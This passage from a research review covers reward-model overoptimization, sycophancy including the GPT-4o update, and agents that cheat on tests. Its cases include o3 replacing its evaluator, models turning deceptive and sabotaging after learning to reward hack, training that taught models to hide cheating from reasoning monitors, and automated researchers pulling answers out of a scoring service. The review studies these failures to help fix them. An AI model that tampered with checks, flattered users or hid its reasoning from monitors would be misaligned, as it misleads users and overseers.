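Measuring this requires knowing the true quality of a policy's responses at every stage of optimization, which would take a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They then trained "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. When a policy was optimized against a proxy, the gold model's scores could be used to check whether its responses were actually improving.

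They optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so the policy itself doesn't change. The other way was ordinary reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

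$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

$R$ is the improvement in gold score over the starting policy. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimization pays off at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's mistakes eat up the gains. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the formulas give these values:

| Distance $d$ | True improvement, best-of-$n$ | True improvement, reinforcement learning |
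|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 1 | **0.50** (peak) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | −0.98 | **1.36** (peak) |
| 4 | −4.00 | 1.23 |
| 7.39 | −19.9 | 0 |

For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, which is 1 here, and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. The distance depends only on $n$, because the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. In this example, quality is highest when picking the best of about 6 responses, and picking the best of about 147 is no better than picking one at random. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, which is about 2.72 here.

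The table doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer, because Gao and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method, and reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from its start for the same rise in proxy score. They also say that their formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d = 0$. They tested the best-of-$n$ formula more strictly. They chose it using results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

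Two things probably explain why true quality rises and then falls as the reward model's score increases. First, the scores contain noise, so the top response out of 1,000 is often one that the model overrates. Noise alone would slow the rise in true quality but not reverse it. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model would learn to favor length, and the policy would keep adding words long after they stopped helping.

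### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so optimization could go further before it did harm. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and its quality peaked at almost the same distance. That is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the proxy's errors sooner, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

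In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the widely used KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the true quality was no better than without the penalty. They compare its effect to stopping training early, and warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

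$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If $K$ is large enough not to matter, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the gain by only about 12%. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons give would take a trillion. The rule also says that a developer with more labels can let the policy move further, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

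The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. The formula fitted well, but another simple curve did about equally well.

These experiments all treat the gold model as right by definition, so they measure how badly a proxy copies the gold model but not how badly the gold model represents what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and mention recursive reward modeling as an approach to the second kind of error. Sycophancy is the best-documented case of that error.

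### Learning to agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek people's approval in unwanted ways, usually by agreeing with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

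To find out whether human feedback was responsible for the sycophancy, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, then fitted a model to predict people's choices from those features. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, and truthfulness was also among them in some analyses. No single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. When the researchers optimized responses against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

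*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a small bias toward agreement can become a large one. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under the KL penalty, which DPO also uses. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its responses, and the reward model scores those responses one point higher than corrections. With a penalty strength of 1, training raises the rate of agreement to 40%. Halving the penalty strength raises it to 65% instead. If corrections scored higher, the same training would reduce sycophancy.

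In one study, public reward models scored responses to many questions that contained a user's mistake. For each question, 64 responses agreed with the mistake and 64 corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Best-of-$n$ selection then made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) doubt that people's preference for agreement is as general as this suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they point out that agreeing with a correct claim isn't a fault. In three preference datasets, people chose the more agreeable response more often, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. On invalid moral claims, people favored the more agreeable response by 23.4 points in votes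 from Chatbot Arena, but slightly favored the less agreeable one in a dataset that sampled annotators from five countries.

I think the two results are consistent, because a weak average preference can hide a strong one on particular questions, and optimization acts on each question separately. The Meta study also found causes that matter more as developers rely less on human labels. Training a small model against an AI judge whose rubric emphasized values such as empathy raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points, compared with a rubric that played them down. Putting a profile of the user right before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, with no training.

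### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began to withdraw the update the next day.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), saying that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It published no experiment that separated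 the causes.

OpenAI's checks failed to catch the model's sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and it released the model based on the automated tests and the user trial. A trial that asks users whether they like a model can't detect sycophancy, because sycophantic answers please them.

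Thumbs-up ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that these ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings from separate labelers, because people tend to favor answers that share their own misconceptions. If they are right, the same problem would apply to the 2018 agenda, whose basic setup has one user set the task and judge the result.

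Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes OpenAI's explanation of why several ChatGPT models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with this reward model learned to mention them, and OpenAI used their outputs to train further models. The habit harmed no one, but it was unintended and spread beyond the model in which it started.

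### Agents that cheat on tests

By 2025, developers were also training models with verifiable rewards, and models found ways to cheat on those too.

METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI models, gave examples of this behavior in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Most come from OpenAI's o3. In one, the model had to write a fast program but instead found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed and returned it. In another, it replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success.

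METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one large set of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks where the model could read the scoring code, and on one of those tasks o3 cheated in every run. METR thinks it may have missed some cases. It knew of one comparable instance among the people who had done the same tasks with money at stake.

Newer models can recognize when a plan goes against what the user wants, unlike the boat that circled in the lagoon, which had no concept of a race. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made little difference. On one task it planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer had intended. With 20 runs per prompt, these differences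 could be due to chance.

This bears on Assumption 1, that a machine can learn what users intend. In a sense the assumption has held up better than one could have hoped in 2018, since o3 can describe the intention without any special training. But training rewarded the score, and a model can understand an intention without acting on it. Rogero cites a later test by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organization, of how o3 handled conflicts between what people wanted and what a grading program would reward. The model favored what the grader would reward, and did so more as training went on.

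METR didn't train the model during its evaluations, so the cheating there is only indirect evidence of what happens in training. OpenAI supplied more direct evidence in March 2025, when Bowen Baker and colleagues published the written reasoning of models in training. Rogero reproduces passages of that reasoning about making a verification step always return "true". Rogero also reports that the research group Transluce examined real coding sessions and often found agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work.

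It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Of the studies Rogero compares, two found that they mostly do, though each found an exception in one developer's models, and one found the opposite.

### From cheating to worse behavior

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat can change a model's behavior beyond the cheating itself. In Rogero's summary, models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, although the training hadn't rewarded any of that. RLHF then removed the bad behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only in casual chats would have missed it.

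A later experiment, in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), supports the link between reward hacking and misalignment. Misalignment rose clearly when models began to reward hack, but not in runs that never learned to do so. This is a correlation between training runs, but the effect of a remedy called inoculation prompting makes a causal link more plausible. It involves telling the model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable. Models trained this way still learned to exploit the test, but they were following instructions when they did, and their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that had never cheated.

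One explanation, which nobody has established, is that a model which cheats against its instructions learns that it is the kind of model that does forbidden things. *Shallow Beliefs* tested a related idea by training a model on invented documents to make it believe that reward hacking is compatible with good behavior. The model professed this belief even under hostile questioning, but according to the paper's subtitle, it wasn't protected.

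### Gaming, tampering and the 2018 forecast

Most of the recent cases fit the agenda's division of reward hacking into gaming and tampering:

| Case | What the model exploited | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Overoptimized proxy reward models | responses that the reward model overrates | gaming |
| Sycophancy, including the GPT-4o update | judgments or ratings that favor agreement | gaming |
| Goblins | a reward model's taste for creatures | gaming |
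| Returning the stored correct answer | access to what the scoring system had computed | between the two |
| Replacing the evaluator | the code that produces the score | tampering |

The fourth case is hard to classify because the scoring program still compares two answers as designed. In the same run, though, o3 also tampered with how the program measured its speed.

In 2018, Leike and colleagues called the examples of tampering "somewhat contrived". Their own example was Super Mario World, where a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. They said tampering might or might not become a practical problem, depending on how well developers followed good software design.

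Their description of the examples is out of date. Commercial models now rewrite the code that scores them without researchers designing the test to provoke it. In 2026, according to Rogero, OpenAI's models attacked outside organizations' systems, apparently to improve their test scores. The condition they attached has held up better, since METR's cases happened where the agent could read or change the scoring code.

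The tampering in these cases targeted automatic checks. None of the models altered a learned reward model or the feedback that trained it, the danger that most worried early theorists of tampering. This may be partly because a chatbot can only write text for its reward model to score, while a coding agent works on a computer that may also hold its test.

### How far the remedies go

The agenda's main answer to reward gaming was to keep collecting feedback while the policy trains. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what that is worth. If developers split the same total distance into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final quality rises by

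$$\beta\, d \log k$$

In the example above, with $d = 2.72$, a single reward model gives an improvement of 1.36, and four rounds give about 3.24. These figures are derived rather than measured in an experiment. The derivation assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, so that the policy can learn as much from the tenth reward model as from the first, and the researchers say this assumption must fail beyond some number of rounds. More rounds also don't reduce the part of the error that comes from noisy scores. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found doesn't show whether more rounds would help, because their theory assumes that developers choose which responses to compare before learning anything about their quality. Fresh feedback on what the policy has just learned to do could help much more per label.

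The best evidence for collecting new feedback is still the Atari work, where it kept agents from exploiting the reward model for long. New feedback can correct the reward model's mistakes about what the judge prefers, but not the judge's own mistakes. In the GPT-4o update, the thumbs-up ratings were new feedback, and OpenAI believes they probably made the model's behavior worse. Two days of public use exposed the problem, and people at OpenAI looked at the behavior and decided it was wrong.

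Other remedies for a flawed learned reward are narrower. A later section covers ensembles of reward models, along with the agenda's uncertainty estimates. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It is a penalty on agreeing with false beliefs, and in the example of the model that starts at 20%, a penalty of exactly one point would keep it there. They haven't trained a model this way, and the method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which a policy could learn to fool. The Meta team suggests rebalancing the preference data to include more cases where a good answer corrects the user.

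The most dependable measure against cheating on automatic tests is to make the scoring harder to interfere with, as the agenda suggested for tampering. Rogero reports that studies generally agree this reduces cheating. Some cheating remains, because models often look for another route when one is blocked, and developers can't foresee every route.

Developers can also have a second model read the agent's reasoning. In a pilot, OpenAI ran METR's detector on 2,752 past requests to o3 and sent METR the most suspicious ones along with a random sample. METR confirmed that the detector had found real reasoning about cheating. Penalizing the model for what a detector catches is riskier, because OpenAI's researchers found that this can teach models to keep cheating without revealing it in their reasoning. METR therefore recommends fixing the test when cheating is detected instead of punishing the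 model. It also warns that if obvious cheating disappears, developers will have to check more carefully whether the cheating has stopped.

Inoculation prompting has so far worked best against the wider damage caused by cheating, but it doesn't stop the cheating itself during training, and its protection is incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide the misbehavior "behind contextual triggers", so that it returns in particular situations. Anthropic's researchers recommend inoculation prompting only as one of several defenses.

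Leike, by then at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In his essay *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that the first models with heavy reinforcement learning worried him in early 2025, including a Claude model that "loves hacking test cases". Within six months, Anthropic's later models scored much better in tests where AI systems try to provoke misbehavior and judge the result, a method he calls very imperfect. He credits the improvement to simple measures such as extra training examples and synthetic data for the reward model, and says these fixes rely on people being able to read and understand what the models produce. He wrote the essay before the 2026 attacks on outside systems.

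## 2023 to 2026: training on tasks that people cannot judge reliably

Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that once people can no longer understand what a model produces, alignment work will feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved. DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling as a way to solve it.

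In his July 2024 talk, Leike described two general approaches. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people judge. The other approach relies on generalization, with people training a model on tasks they can judge and counting on it to behave well on tasks they can't. The most extreme version of this second approach is to collect ordinary human feedback and hope the model has grasped what people value. Leike was skeptical of that version but thought researchers should test it.

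### A small model teaching a large one

In 2023, nobody could study how people would supervise a system much more capable than themselves, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike, had a small language model supervise a large one in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They thought this might work because the large model may already understand the task, in which case the supervisor only has to bring out that knowledge. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked.

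The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers train the small model, or teacher, on correct answers and have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. They train the large model, or student, on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They measure success by the performance gap recovered (PGR). In the notation of *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), this is

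$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the teacher gets 70% of the answers right, the large model gets 90% after training on correct answers, and the student gets 80%. The student has recovered half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as the large model trained on correct answers.

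Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR after plain training on the teacher's labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, such as judging sentiment | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | encouraging the student to trust itself, which raised PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
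| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some small gaps | going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT response people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% | extra training on the responses without the preferences, which added about 10 to 20 points |

With unlimited data, plain training would teach the student to copy its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, and the PGR would be zero. Something similar began to happen on the preference task. When the gap between teacher and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Stopping training at the peak would have added about 5 points, but a developer needs the correct answers to find the peak.

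The most successful remedy on the language benchmarks adds a term to the student's loss that rewards it for being confident in its own prediction, even when that prediction differs from the teacher's label. Students trained this way copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. The method did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small, and it didn't help on every dataset.

The chess remedy is more like recursive reward modeling. The smallest model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which labels examples for the next, and so on through two intermediate sizes. Accuracy kept rising with several small steps, whereas with a single jump it leveled off as the gap between the models widened. The researchers could measure the error at every level, which the experiments with human judges never did systematically. But the task stayed the same throughout, and each model replaced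 the previous judge, whereas in the 2018 scheme it would have helped a person. In early tests, the method also helped only a little on language benchmarks and not at all on the preference task.

### What it suggests about RLHF

The preference task is the most relevant of the three because its student is a reward model. In his talk, Leike called the poor result "some amount of evidence" that RLHF won't scale. Once models become more capable than the people who label their responses, those people will be the weak teachers. If students then generalize as poorly as they did on this task, developers will get strong models that use only part of their ability.

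He added that this is reasoning by analogy. People can usually still tell whether a chatbot's response is good, and they differ from small models. Burns and colleagues explain why the analogy may be too optimistic. Future models will have learned from a great deal of human writing, so they may find human mistakes easy to copy. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but nobody had trained them to imitate small models. Their training data probably also included people's solutions to similar problems, whereas a superhuman model would have no such examples of superhuman work.

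The preference experiment also covered only the first half of reward modeling, training the reward model. Burns and colleagues did not go on to train a policy against that model to see how soon the policy would exploit its errors, a test they list as future work. They also did not know why results were so much worse on the preference task than on the language benchmarks.

Later work supports the concern about wide gaps. On OpenAI's image-recognition version of the test, *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR was high when the teacher was nearly as good as the student could become, and fell steadily as the gap widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical limits set mainly by the quality of the teacher and by what the student is trained to optimize. It recommends using a teacher whose confidence matches its accuracy and not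 training the student for too long.

Recursive reward modeling is meant to improve people's judgments, while Burns and colleagues accept flawed judgments and try to get a model trained on them to perform better than those judgments would suggest. They consider the two approaches complementary, since a person could judge with an assistant's help and a model could then generalize beyond those judgments.

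Leike argued in the same talk that getting models to use their full ability would go a long way toward solving the problem of models that deceive people. Developers use models as reward models and as monitors that watch for misbehavior. If those models used their full ability, an agent of similar size would get away with less. An agent that put all its ability into its task would also have none left for plotting, although it could wait for a rare opportunity and spend only a little effort checking for it. The argument about monitors works only if misbehavior is easier to detect than to produce, which is another form of Assumption 2 and is doubtful for well-hidden flaws.

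*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, is more hopeful. It says that models have arguably already passed the level at which reliable human supervision could make them safe, but that alignment is still improving rather than leveling off "as RLHF runs out of steam". Burns and colleagues predicted problems for plain RLHF without further work, and by 2026 developers had added many other methods, so the two accounts are compatible.

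### Agents that grade their own helpers

In some later systems, models rather than an AI-assisted person judge intermediate work. Recursive agents, for example, split a task and give the parts to copies of themselves, which can split them again. A program can often check the final result, but nobody has the correct answers to the subtasks that the agents invent.

In October 2026, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, presented a method called SERA that trains such an agent to judge its helpers. Before delegating a subtask, the agent writes a short rubric of success criteria and gives each one a weight. The rubric is final before the helper starts, so the agent can't fit it to what the helper does. Afterward, a separate run of the same model marks the helper's work and calculates a score:

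$$s = g \sum_j w_j c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the mark from 0 to 1 on criterion $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, and $g$ is 1 if the helper finished the subtask and 0 if it didn't. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the marks are 1, 0.5 and 0, a finished subtask scores 0.65. The helper is trained to raise this score.

Because one model writes the criteria, does the work and marks it, it could learn to give itself high scores for bad work. As a safeguard, the model tries the same subtask several times, and a program or an outside AI judge determines which attempts succeeded. The model learns to write rubrics that score successes above failures by a set margin. It earns a separate reward for delegating a large share of the work on tasks that succeed.

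The researchers tested SERA with a 4-billion-parameter model in two text environments. In TextCraft-Synth, agents craft items from recipes. In TextWorld-Sync, they coordinate work under constraints such as shared resources. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier recursive method, with a pass-or-fail verdict on each subtask | 68.9 | 51.9 |
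| Rubric scores, without training the rubrics or rewarding delegation | 72.3 | 51.1 |
| Rubric scores with trained rubrics | 74.8 | 60.3 |
| Trained rubrics and a reward for delegation (full SERA) | 74.3 | 65.1 |

Untrained rubrics were no better than pass-or-fail verdicts in TextWorld-Sync, but training them produced a large gain. SERA also consulted the outside judge about 36,000 times during training, compared with 148,000 for the earlier method. A rubric can spread scores widely and still rank attempts in the wrong order. When the researchers also rewarded rubrics for wide spread, regardless of which attempts had succeeded, the success rate in TextCraft-Synth fell from 74.8% to 65.8%.

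SERA's small model already breaks an evaluation into parts by itself in simple environments, which Leike had expected only in the very distant future. Unlike in the 2018 scheme, its agents also divide up the work, as in iterated amplification. No person judges anything during training, and the same network is both helper and evaluator.

SERA also needs verified outcomes. A program checks the final result, and a program or an outside model checks a sample of the subtasks. The researchers acknowledge that the model might learn to game its own scores. They also don't know how well the method would work with fewer or noisier checks, which are the conditions DeepMind wanted the recursion for.

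### Claude as the researcher

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike. The team gave the weak-to-strong supervision problem to AI agents that they call automated alignment researchers. They chose this problem because performance gap recovered (PGR) is a number, so an agent can find out whether an idea worked without a person judging its research.

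The teacher was an open model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people prefer. Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% of the gap on this kind of task. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. One of these trained the strong model to write critiques that help the weak teacher judge, which is close to recursive reward modeling with a small model in place of the person. The best of the four methods reached a PGR of 0.23.

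Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each in its own isolated computer environment, and shared findings on a forum. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and sent their predictions to a scoring service. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the best method reached 0.97. The project cost about $18,000.

Most of the methods were fairly intuitive. One reached 0.75 by training the student on only half of the teacher's labels, favoring labels that matched those of examples the student represented as similar. Another reached 0.78 by estimating how reliable the teacher was on different kinds of examples and combining the teacher's labels with the student's own predictions. Both use the student's knowledge to correct the teacher, as the 2023 confidence method does.

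Anthropic announced that Claude had improved on the human result "dramatically", but the comparison has weaknesses. The two people tuned existing methods for a week, while the agents had 800 hours and could try anything. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods by their test-set scores, which makes the 0.97 too high by an unknown amount.

Trying the methods on new problems is a fairer test. The best method also worked for judging math and programming answers. Another worked on math but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were worse for code. The researchers then applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and preference data. The gain was half a point, which could be noise. They suspect they didn't draw out the model's opinions well enough, since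 they only had it choose between A and B in a single word.

The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On math, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the correct one.
- On code, they ran the programs to see which ones worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student.
- They extracted correct answers from the scoring service by submitting both possible labels for one example and keeping the one that raised the score.

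Because of the first two, the researchers developed methods on the preference task and used math and code only to check them. They recommend testing every method the agents discover on entirely new data. Anyone who hands this kind of research to agents therefore faces the agenda's reward hacking problem again in the research itself.

### Fixing failures that have a benchmark

Anthropic built on the April study in August 2026 with the report *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents correct ten known faults, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed could train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and couldn't use examples from a stronger model.

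An agent's score was based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result its method closed. On a benchmark where a perfect score is 1, going from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a poor result on any one of them sharply lowered the combined score. With two benchmarks, closing 50% of the gap on one and 2% on the other gives a combined score of 10%, while an ordinary average would give 26%.

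For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced misbehavior in almost all of the automated conversations designed to provoke it. But scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers' check on general ability missed these drops because it had so few test questions that it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

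The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each figure for the agents is the best of about 150 scored methods. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

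This time, a monitor program had to approve the code for each method. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). Most cases were repeated runs of the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and none produced a reported result. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In a final trial, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best used about 2,400 examples. After training on them, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the agenda's idea that each model could help align the next. But the two models were very close in ability,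 and the early version had already received some alignment training.

The agents did research, whereas the assistants proposed in 2018 were meant to help a person judge. People still decided what counted as a fault and chose the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that someone can already measure, and contrast these with scalable oversight, which they consider hard to supervise. A similarly cautious post on Windows on Theory argues that AI can help with alignment experiments but won't be "a magic bullet", and that people can't wait for it to solve alignment because companies will keep using AI for more important work in the meantime.

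A reader's comment under *Alignment is not solved* raises another problem with handing research over to a few closely related models. Human researchers correct one another partly because they make different mistakes, but copies of one model may share errors of judgment that could affect every part of the work. The Anthropic studies found some of this sameness. In April, agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few ideas, and in August, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach. Scores still rose, but they could rise even if the agents shared a mistake that the benchmark can't detect.

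### Leike's two assessments in 2026

In *Alignment is not solved*, written at the start of 2026, Leike says that Anthropic hadn't made much progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear right answer, even though its scalable oversight research had focused on them for "a good chunk of 2025". His team didn't really know why. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques had little to improve. If so, they may have been testing on the wrong tasks, and the methods could still work on better ones, but they had no good way to find out.

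Leike argued that automated alignment research, though itself a hard fuzzy task, might not need this problem solved first, because some parts of it already have a usable measure. He named PGR for scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalization. The April study followed this plan. When it came out, Leike (2026) described it on X as "fully autonomous progress on scalable oversight research".

On 8 May, Leike wrote in another post on X, *The Evolution of AI Alignment Research Over a Decade*, that "we made some good progress on scalable oversight". He didn't say which work he meant, and the post looks back over more than ten years in the field. The April study is the most likely recent candidate because he had described it in nearly the same words.

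If that is right, the two statements are compatible, because they use the same term for different things. The essay is about tasks where nobody can say for certain which answer is better. The April study used tasks with known answers, which the researchers hid from the agents and used for scoring. Leike (2026) connected the two in another post on the day the study was released, writing that most alignment research isn't crisp enough to score this way, and that progress on weak supervision would let the agents move on to fuzzier problems, where people can supervise them only weakly. The April agents hadn't yet tried such problems. In the one test on a production model, the method made no measurable difference.

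## The paper's other proposals, from uncertainty estimates to safety certificates

Besides the reward model and the recursion, Leike and colleagues listed ten approaches that might carry reward modeling to harder tasks, and five ways to give people grounds for trusting the result. Developers now use several of these every day, though often in a form the paper didn't describe. For others, the best experiments took place in small simulated worlds. (The early Atari work had already tested online feedback.)

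### Adopted: existing data, instructions in words and red-teaming

Films and books contain a lot of information about what people want. Leike and colleagues saw two ways to use them. Developers could pay people to annotate them, or use unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from the raw material without labels. In a footnote, Leike and colleagues estimate that all the films over 40 minutes long in the Internet Movie Database run for about 500,000 hours. Annotating them would cost about $50 million if the work took ten times as long as watching and cost $10 an hour.

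Language models used the unsupervised approach, with text instead of film. Pretraining on text probably did more than any of the other nine approaches to reduce the human feedback needed, although the paper gave it only one short paragraph.

The paper also proposed reward models that take an instruction in ordinary language as input. The block-moving agent of 2018 used a similar reward model, with instructions written in a small formal grammar. People now give chatbots their goals in ordinary language and give AI judges their criteria as text. The paper also expected instructions to be a separate channel that would be harder to fake than anything the agent observes in its environment. This benefit has been harder to get, because a language model typically receives its user's request and the web page it has just opened as one sequence of text, so it can treat a sentence hidden in the page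 as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

For adversarial training, Leike and colleagues wanted agents to look for flaws in the reward model, as a company's red team does with its security, and the user to review what they found. DeepMind used people as the attackers for Sparrow, and Anthropic now uses a model. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike calls automated auditing Anthropic's best measure of alignment. An auditing agent gets a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make the target model misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript.

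The auditor attacks the finished policy, whereas the 2018 proposal had an agent attack the reward model. A model reviews the failures, a job the paper assigned to the user. Leike writes that Claude also does most of his team's transcript reading. Automation largely removes the burden of human judgments, a concern in the paper, but a failure the judge doesn't recognize may never reach a person.

### Adopted in changed form: uncertainty estimates

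Leike and colleagues wanted uncertainty estimates partly to make agents cautious and partly for active learning, in which the software asks people about the cases where their answers would be most informative. The usual way to estimate uncertainty is with an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same job. If the models disagree about a response, at least one is wrong. The researchers called ensembles a very strong baseline but warned that existing techniques weren't good enough for inputs unlike the training data.

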